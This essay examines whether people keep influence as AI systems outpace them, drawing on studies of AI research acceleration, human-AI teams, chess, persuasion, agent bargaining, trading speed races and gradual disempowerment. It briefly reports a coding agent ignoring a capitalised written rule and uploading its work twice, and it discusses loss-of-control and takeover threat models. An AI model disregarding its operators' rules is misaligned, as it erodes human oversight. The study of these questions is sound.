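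In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post about its efforts to automate research, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities. Setting priorities is the most important part of research for people to keep if influence means that outcomes depend on their wishes. But how much effect their choices have depends on whether they can tell good research from bad and refuse the next step a system recommends.

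Later evidence concerns how much this delegation speeds up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure. It also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

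Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, far more than the measured acceleration. The two figures measure different things, because a researcher may finish one task much faster and then wait for computers or other people. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on users' impressions of how much AI is doing for them.

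Outsiders know even less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. So the public has to trust METR, METR has to rely partly on what Anthropic shows it, and Anthropic relies partly on Claude.

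Anthropic expects to delegate more. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, released the day before, had reached the threshold. Critics have accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #196* (thezvi, 2026), thinks the company has no plan at all, and notes that Amodei replied to the accusations at length.

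Amodei announced at the end of November that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Its author, who uses AI coding agents every day, compares the promise to the written rules he gives them. One agent ignored a rule written in capital letters and uploaded its work twice.

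## How do people fare with AI systems that outperform them?

Anthropic's figures measure how much work its staff have handed over, but not whether the people who supervise that work still improve it. Other researchers have tested this by comparing people, AI systems and teams of both on the same tasks. They have also pitted AI systems against people in arguments, and strong AI systems against weak ones in bargaining.

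### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did a task. Because the tasks varied so much, the paper reports differences in standard deviations. On average, the human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

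When people were better than the AI, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

One of the experiments gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks, and the share of correct answers shows both patterns:

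| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so overruling the AI is right only when the AI is wrong. The AI judged 73% of the reviews correctly, so someone who overruled it at random would usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Overruling it at random on one review in eleven would lower the score to 69%. To raise the score, people had to find reviews on which the AI was wrong more than half the time, which was unlikely when their own judgement was barely better than chance. With the birds, people seem to have known when to ignore the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, though only as a hypothesis.

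Overruling an AI successfully gets harder as the AI improves. If it is wrong in only 1% of cases, then to avoid making results worse, a person has to pick out cases where its mistakes are at least 50 times as common as usual.

The people judging hotel reviews influenced the results only when they overruled the AI, and on balance they made the results less accurate. An employer who wanted accurate answers would have done better to leave them out. This reasoning applies only to questions that have a right answer. If a town council overrules an AI planner because residents would rather have a park than a car park, nobody can mark the decision as an error.

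Most of the systems in those experiments were simpler than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which had been in the earlier review. They found the same pattern. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but human-AI teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. The second figure is based on far fewer results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

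The newer loss looks larger than the older one, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different, so the difference doesn't show that people are becoming more of a hindrance. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. Dividing work this way may keep people useful, although the studies that did so may have differed in other ways too. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

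### How long did people remain useful in chess?

Chess offers a much longer record than any of these experiments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people could still improve on the best programs for years afterwards. In 2005 the German correspondence player Arno Nickel, who was allowed to use ordinary chess programs, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of people and programs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The players on these teams, known as centaurs, said they had learned where their judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was stronger overall.

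In chess, people remained useful partners for at least eleven years after a machine had beaten the best of them. Tournaments show that teams of people and engines were still ahead in 2008, but there is no equally good evidence for when they fell behind. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that human help can become redundant or even harmful as engines improve, but they don't give a year. Part of the reason is that few researchers have looked. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that cooperation between people and AI was one of the less explored subjects. They also warn that an engine can improve a person's play even when the person adds nothing to the engine's.

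A weaker player might still have something to add in principle. *Modeling the Centaur* simulated a chess team made up of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. In each position, either a chess expert or a neural network chose which program's move to play. Choosing well could help the team a lot, because Maia's move was sometimes the better one for the team. But the expert could recognise only a small part of these opportunities, and more expertise soon stopped helping. The neural network, trained without any chess expertise, chose better than the expert did.

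This is only a simulation, and Maia can't study a position for three days as Nickel could. Still, it suggests that people could keep contributing good ideas after they could no longer tell which ones were good. A machine would then determine when to use their ideas.

Chess is probably an unfavourable case for people, because the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A business has to deal with new laws and customers who change their minds, so human advice might stay useful longer there. On the other hand, people had only one kind of program to understand in chess, and decades to study it.

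### Arguing with an AI system

In persuasion, the less capable side is often both the opponent and the audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

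| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but didn't close it, and the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

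When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

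The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more, since its lead disappeared once the researchers limited both the length and the pace of its replies. Courts and parliaments already limit speaking time, which might similarly protect a slower side. Private chats have no such limits by default.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after chatting with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

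The effects of a single conversation mostly wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. It is unknown whether daily conversations, which some people already have with chatbots, would sustain the effects.

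The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend, a family doctor, or a good speaker in the same room might beat the AI.

The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so any influence was theirs, and the results don't show AI systems gaining influence at the expense of people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues expect similar systems to strengthen whoever can afford the best ones, or the companies that decide which causes their models will support. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with larger ones. In either case, the people being persuaded are in much the same position, because they have to judge a large number of claims that they can't check.

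### Bargaining through unequal agents

Someone who can't match an AI system could have another AI system deal with it for them, but the two systems may also be unequal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer and seller both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. No people took part, and another language model had estimated the wholesale costs.

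To see what the weaker side lost, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Three weaker models in the buyer's place got discounts of 3.0% to 5.1%, so they paid 1% to 2% more. Weak sellers did much worse, accepting 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 had obtained as a seller.

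The weakest buyer gave up half the discount that a strong one could get, although the loss looks trivial as a share of the price. The loss was limited partly because the retail price was public. Sellers' losses could be serious even as a share of the price. A seller who normally makes $15 on a $100 sale would have about $1 left after a 14% price cut.

Weak agents also made mistakes that a sensible buyer would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. These models are now old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The gap between strong and weak agents could remain, though, because better models become available to both sides.

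Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents of unequal capability by having them trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then bargained on their behalf for a week, each with $100 to spend and without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

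Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price, whether they were buying or selling. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people with a weaker agent couldn't compensate with better instructions.

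Few of them seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

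That comparison is too small to prove that people couldn't tell the difference. Chance would have been an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. People may also have cared more about getting a snowboard they liked than about saving $2. But ordinary customers would find it even harder to notice a loss, because they would never see what a better agent could have got them.

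In both studies, other people gained what the owners of the weaker agents lost. Unequal agents can therefore shift influence from some humans to others even if AI systems gain none. A customer can avoid such losses by switching to a better agent, as long as she knows that hers is worse and can afford to switch.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

AI systems do not beat people at everything they try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data have changed too much for a model to handle. For each question, the agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, computing time for experiments and six days to write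 a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

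The two agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but abandoned the promising ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

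Knowing how to run an experiment is evidently a different skill from knowing whether it's worth running. People who can judge which experiments are worth running can still direct agents that are better than they are at running them. This is good evidence against treating the capability gap as a single number, either above or below the human level. It also fits METR's conclusion, a few months later, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to Anthropic's research on its own.

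This evidence is limited. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but more capable models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

The human advantage in judgement may also be smaller than the scores suggest. The system's built-in AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents wrote and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Perhaps the agents could recognise bad research but didn't act on what they knew, or perhaps the AI reviewer rejects everything. Nobody can tell which from these two papers, because neither deserved to be accepted.

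### Would small losses add up?

Losing 1% or 2% on each purchase can reduce a household's savings by a much larger percentage. Suppose that a household earns £100, spends £90 and saves £10. If a weak agent makes everything cost 2% more, the same shopping costs £91.80 and the household saves £8.20, which is 18% less. After a few decades it would own much less than a household with a better agent, even without counting any losses to better investors.

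Whether this happens to whole populations depends on who has access to good agents, which the experiments controlled. If everyone could rent equally good agents, the losses would mostly disappear. If agents became expensive, or the best ones worked only for large companies, the same people would lose year after year. Project Deal assigned agents at random, so its results can show what a better agent is worth but not who will have one.

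The results on persuasion are even harder to extrapolate. The experiments tested one persuader at a time, with no opponent replying the next day. In a real campaign, both sides could use the same AI system, and their effects might cancel out. People might also grow suspicious of long, fluent messages after receiving thousands of them. Or they might come to trust a chatbot that had been right about everything they could check, and follow it on matters they couldn't.

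The studies of teams leave out the competition that pushes companies to delegate. Researchers wanted to measure how people affect a team's score, so they kept people in the team even when that lowered the score. In a company, how quickly people lose such roles depends on the size of the capability gap, how serious their mistakes are, and who bears the consequences. But experiments also give people little time to learn a system's weaknesses, and the centaurs succeeded because they knew their programs well.

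Participants also left these experiments with their jobs, savings and votes intact, whatever the AI had done. Someone who loses a real negotiation goes into the next one with less money and perhaps fewer people willing to take her side. An experiment that lasts a week and starts everyone with $100 can't measure how far such losses would compound.

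## What does a large difference in speed add?

In the persuasion experiments, the AI seems to have beaten the debaters mostly by saying more in the same time, which a faster mind can do even if it thinks no better. A gap in speed is easier to remedy than a gap in quality of thought. If two minds think equally well, the slower one can understand everything the faster one has done, given enough time, so a pause helps it. More time would not make up for a gap in quality as large as the one that keeps a chimpanzee from following a game of chess.

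### The argument from speed

Grace, Young and Hart set out the worry in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). They compare it to stopping a car. A driver who takes one second to react at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres before touching the brakes, so even perfect brakes can't help if the obstacle is 20 metres away. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advances in AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
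2. Faster change reduces people's control over events, because they need time to make choices that aren't random.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement hardly matters.
4. If people aren't continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The second step matters most for influence because when someone has to choose before she has read the options, the outcome no longer depends on what she wants. She also can't notice a problem while it is small, or change course after a mistake.

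"Speed" could refer to AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, which AI Impacts treats as a version of the argument from inferiority. It could also refer to new AI systems, weapons or social changes arriving faster than people are used to, which could happen even if every mind involved thought at human speed.

AI Impacts lists several objections. One is that it's unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and the same argument would justify worrying about many of those. This objection is weaker when the minds themselves are faster. The telegraph sped up messages, but people still took just as long to decide what to reply. Another objection is that it's unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival. If people have survived mostly through luck and habit, they may be able to survive without steering, though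 they would still have lost their influence.

The most important objection is that the pace of human participation isn't fixed. AI could help people notice dangers sooner and respond to them faster. A minister who used to wait a week for a briefing might get one in a minute. The more of the decision she still has to think through herself, the less AI can speed it up.

### What a thousandfold gap would do to institutions

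Hanson expects brain emulations, or ems, to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, though this is a guess about a technology nobody has built.

| Calendar time | Time an em would experience |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds to answer a question | 2.8 hours |
| 8 hours of sleep | 11 months |
| One day | 2.7 years |
| Three months' notice | 250 years |
| An 18-month lawsuit | 1,500 years |
| A two-year era | 2,000 years |
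| A four-year term of office | 4,000 years |

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* claims that an em with three years to work on a problem will always beat a human with one day. "Always" is too strong, because a good mathematician may see in an afternoon what a poor one would never find, and three years of thought can't supply facts that nobody has collected. But if the two are equally able lawyers or generals, it's hard to see how the one with a day could often win.

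A four-year term of government would last longer, in em time, than the time since Hammurabi's laws. Ems would presumably want their own elections much more often. People could vote every day, so that ems would see a human election every 2.7 years, a fairly normal interval. But voters would then have to judge nearly three years of decisions each day. They could do this only by relying on a summary, and whoever wrote it would gain much of the influence that the daily vote was supposed to protect.

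Human courts would have similar trouble. Even an emergency order issued within a day would come 2.7 em years after the request. Ems who mostly dealt with each other would probably set up faster courts, and human judges would hear only the disputes that someone still had a reason to bring to them.

Treaties often depend on notice periods. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country withdraw with three months' notice, so that the others have time to react. In those three months, an em government would have 250 years of its own time to prepare its next move, while human diplomats might have time for only a few meetings.

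People could try to write good rules in advance, since a rule can apply to a fast mind without anyone having to think fast. But the rules would have to last a very long time as ems experience it. The US Constitution has been in force for more than two centuries, and ems would live through that much time in about three months. Rules also need to change when circumstances do, and people would usually change them too late. Hanson told MIT IDE that people should get assets or insurance early, be ready to loosen regulations quickly, and perhaps teach their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.

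If the em era lasted only two calendar years, as Hanson thinks it might, it could be nearly over before human institutions responded to it. A parliament elected just before the era began could still be sitting when it ended. A law that took two years to draft and pass would take effect only after the era had ended, long after ems had solved or forgotten the problems it addressed.

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes a more extreme case. Hanson estimates that the slowest ems might run at about a tenth of a billionth of human speed. An em at that speed would experience a thousand calendar years as about three seconds. It might be perfectly safe throughout, but it would have no influence on anything that happened.

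These results depend heavily on the size of the gap. If ems were only ten times as fast as humans, a four-year term would feel to them like 40 years and a lawsuit like 15. People have tolerated rulers and lawsuits that lasted that long.

### Races between trading firms

Financial markets are the best place to study large speed gaps, because exchanges timestamp events to the microsecond (a millionth of a second). In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Computers now handle most of them, and the fastest firms spend heavily on microwave links and on offices next to the exchange.

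Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10, and news from Chicago makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so whoever is first gets the penny, even if everyone saw the same news and understood it equally well.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted these races using the London Stock Exchange's message records from 43 trading days in 2015. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the ones that arrived too late. Ordinary market data leave out these late messages, so nobody had been able to see the races directly.

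A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, which is at least 25,000 times as long. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about half a basis point (0.005%) on trading, so an investor who trades £10,000 of shares loses about 50p. Someone saving for retirement may trade too rarely to notice, and Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about it. Trading has also become cheaper overall since computers replaced trading floors.

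The total is still large, at around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Large investors would save about 17% of one of their main trading costs if the races stopped. Exchanges could stop them with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a fraction of a second and execute them together at one price, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier earns nothing. But as Aquilina and colleagues point out, the firms that profit from the races have a strong incentive to keep the current rules.

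### The flash crash

The races cost slower investors a little at a time, but on 6 May 2010 automated trading threatened some of them with large, sudden losses. Share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, according to a staff report from the SEC and the CFTC, the US regulators of the stock and futures markets.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of how the crash happened. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold more when other traders traded more, even if they were only passing contracts back and forth. In one period of about 14 seconds, fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts among themselves while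 adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their level before the drop. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers the chance to return. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its explanation.

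The pause didn't cover individual shares, many of which kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them on behalf of ordinary customers. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Slower investors therefore had a protection that didn't depend on speed, because whoever runs a market can sometimes undo trades made there.

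Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Over the four days studied, the combined holdings of all the short-term traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so these traders could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

Halts for the whole US stock market had also existed since 1988, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. A safeguard that works without human judgement in the moment depends on how well its designers guessed beforehand what should trigger it.

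Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. *SEC OKs 'flash crash' fix* (Ellis, 2010) reported that the halt applied on every US market, so traders couldn't move to another exchange. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this rule with moving price limits, which block trades outside a set range and pause trading if the price stays at the limit.

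The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limits permanent. It cites evidence that they reduced sudden, temporary price swings, and that when a price reached its limit, the episode ended within five seconds more than 90% of the time. But a range that is too narrow stops trading when there is good reason for a price to move, and one that is too wide lets bad trades through.

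Slower people did well here partly because they controlled the rules and partly because one regulator could require all US stock markets to pause at once. The owners of the fast programs also needed other investors to trust the market. Rival countries have no common regulator that could make them all stop, and an AI company that pauses training has no guarantee that its competitors will too.

People also had plenty of time to learn. Turmoil in August 2015 exposed problems with how shares reopened after a pause, and the exchanges changed the procedure in 2017. The permanent rule came almost nine years after the crash. Trading programs were much faster than people throughout those years, but the market as a whole changed slowly enough for the lessons of 2010 to remain useful in 2019. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have experienced almost 9,000 years in that time.

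### What happened to code review

A much smaller speed-up can already change who makes decisions. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product.)

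Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check, and the median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by giving more of the checking to AI:

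| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | 50% | 50% |

The share of changes that the company's developers reversed after adding them to the product stayed about the same, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But their measures would miss code that slowly became harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

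This gives some support to the argument from speed. People wrote and submitted code faster with AI, reviewers could not keep up, and within months AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were. Nobody had decided that people should understand less of the company's code. The company could have hired more reviewers or slowed down, but its target counted completed pull requests and did not measure how carefully anyone read them.

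It also partly supports the reply that AI speeds up the response to problems. Without AI reviewers, the queue would have been longer or the checks even less thorough. But checking sped up much more than human judgement did. Once a person had begun reviewing it, a pull request labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to be approved than others of similar size by the same developer.

AI can also advise human reviewers without replacing them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, which provided AI reviews of papers alongside human ones. In a survey of authors and reviewers, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and about half thought it had missed points a human reviewer would have caught. The survey shows that many people want such help, but it does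 not show whether they can judge papers faster with it.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, doubts that people can stay involved in writing and reviewing academic papers for long. AI produces text faster than people can read it, so he expects AI eventually to do both. But a conference could prevent this by limiting how many papers each author may submit.

### When the physical world sets the pace

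Extra speed helps most when thinking takes up most of the time. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a claim that a million excellent ems (emulated human brains) working as researchers, each running at a million times human speed, could make AI progress a hundred billion times faster. The calculation multiplies the number of researchers by their speed and quality, as if research consisted only of thought.

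Suppose instead that a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend nine thinking and one waiting for an experiment. The gain from faster thought is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (waiting share + thinking share ÷ speed of thought)

At 1,000 times human speed, the nine months of thinking take under seven hours, but the experiment still takes a month, so the whole project is about ten times faster. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes 24 seconds, but the project is still only about ten times faster. Better planning could shorten or replace some experiments, but not all of them, since nobody can learn the drug's ten-year side effects in two years.

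Distance would slow ems down as well. A message takes roughly 70 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back, and an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that delay as more than a minute. This is one reason to expect ems to crowd together in cities, as Hanson does. He also supposes that half of the em economy's growth might come simply from making more ems, which requires building more computers.

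Slow physical processes give people time to notice what faster minds are doing. A winter wheat crop takes about nine months to grow, or 750 em years. A group of ems that wanted to build an army would have to wait for mines and factories, and humans could watch the trucks arrive. People who controlled the electricity supply could also cut it off, if they understood the danger in time and the ems did not already have another supply.

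This protection is weaker for decisions that mostly involve information, such as who owns a factory, what a contract says or whom voters believe. Concrete takes about 28 days to reach its standard strength, which an em would experience as 77 years. Ems couldn't make it harden much faster, but they could use that time to settle who would own the building.

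## Would political power outlast economic usefulness?

Slow investors had some protection from faster traders because people wrote the exchanges' rules. People might protect themselves from more capable minds in the same way, by keeping control of their governments after losing their jobs and some of their wealth. A vote counts the same no matter how little the voter earns, and voters could tell their governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone a pension. But this would work only if governments kept listening to people whose work, taxes and military service they no longer needed.

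### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would keep political power once they were no longer economically useful. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would function worse if they neglected people too badly. The authors suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

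Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what households want. If wages stopped being the main source of income, companies would have less reason to do so.

Culture works differently, because harmful ideas can spread well. But an ideology that ruined its believers used to weaken as their communities failed, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, such an ideology could keep spreading even if those communities failed.

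States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would make refusal less of a problem and help him stop a protest before it grew.

As in the argument from inferiority, competition is enough to cause this even if AI systems don't want power. Governments compete too, and one that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

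Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one system to spread to the others, which would make it harder for the state to correct people's loss of economic influence. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can afford food and rent, but they depend on the government for both, and the government depends on the companies. A taxpayers' revolt would once have hurt the government, but now the government can stop the protesters' payments. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win laws that let them automate more.

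Disempowerment can be relative, where people may live well but have less and less control over what happens, or absolute, where they can't secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | People grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks | People can't afford land, energy or food in a rich economy |
| Culture | Human art thrives, but AI makes most of what people read and watch | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
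| State | Elections continue and services improve, but votes change little | Officials treat people as a nuisance, under laws nobody can understand |

Indigenous cultures in North America are their example of relative loss. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work and strengthened ties between tribes, but these cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

A loss of influence may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It adds that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. For instance, a parliament might still pass every law but be unable to reject any its AI advisers drafted.

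Kulveit and colleagues reason from how institutions work today and don't test their premise on historical data. But if they are right, groups should have gained political influence when rulers needed or feared them, and lost it when rulers no longer did.

### Did rulers share power because they had to?

In the nineteenth century, rich men who controlled European parliaments gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent revolutions. Its model explains why they gave away votes instead of money.

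Suppose that a poor family earns 10 a year, or 15 if the government taxes the rich as heavily as the poor would like. A revolution would destroy some of the country's wealth but leave the family with 13 every year. The poor are organised enough to revolt only in some years, and the rich share their income only in those years. If *q* is the fraction of years with a threat, and the family values all years equally, then:

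average income without the vote = 10 + 5*q*

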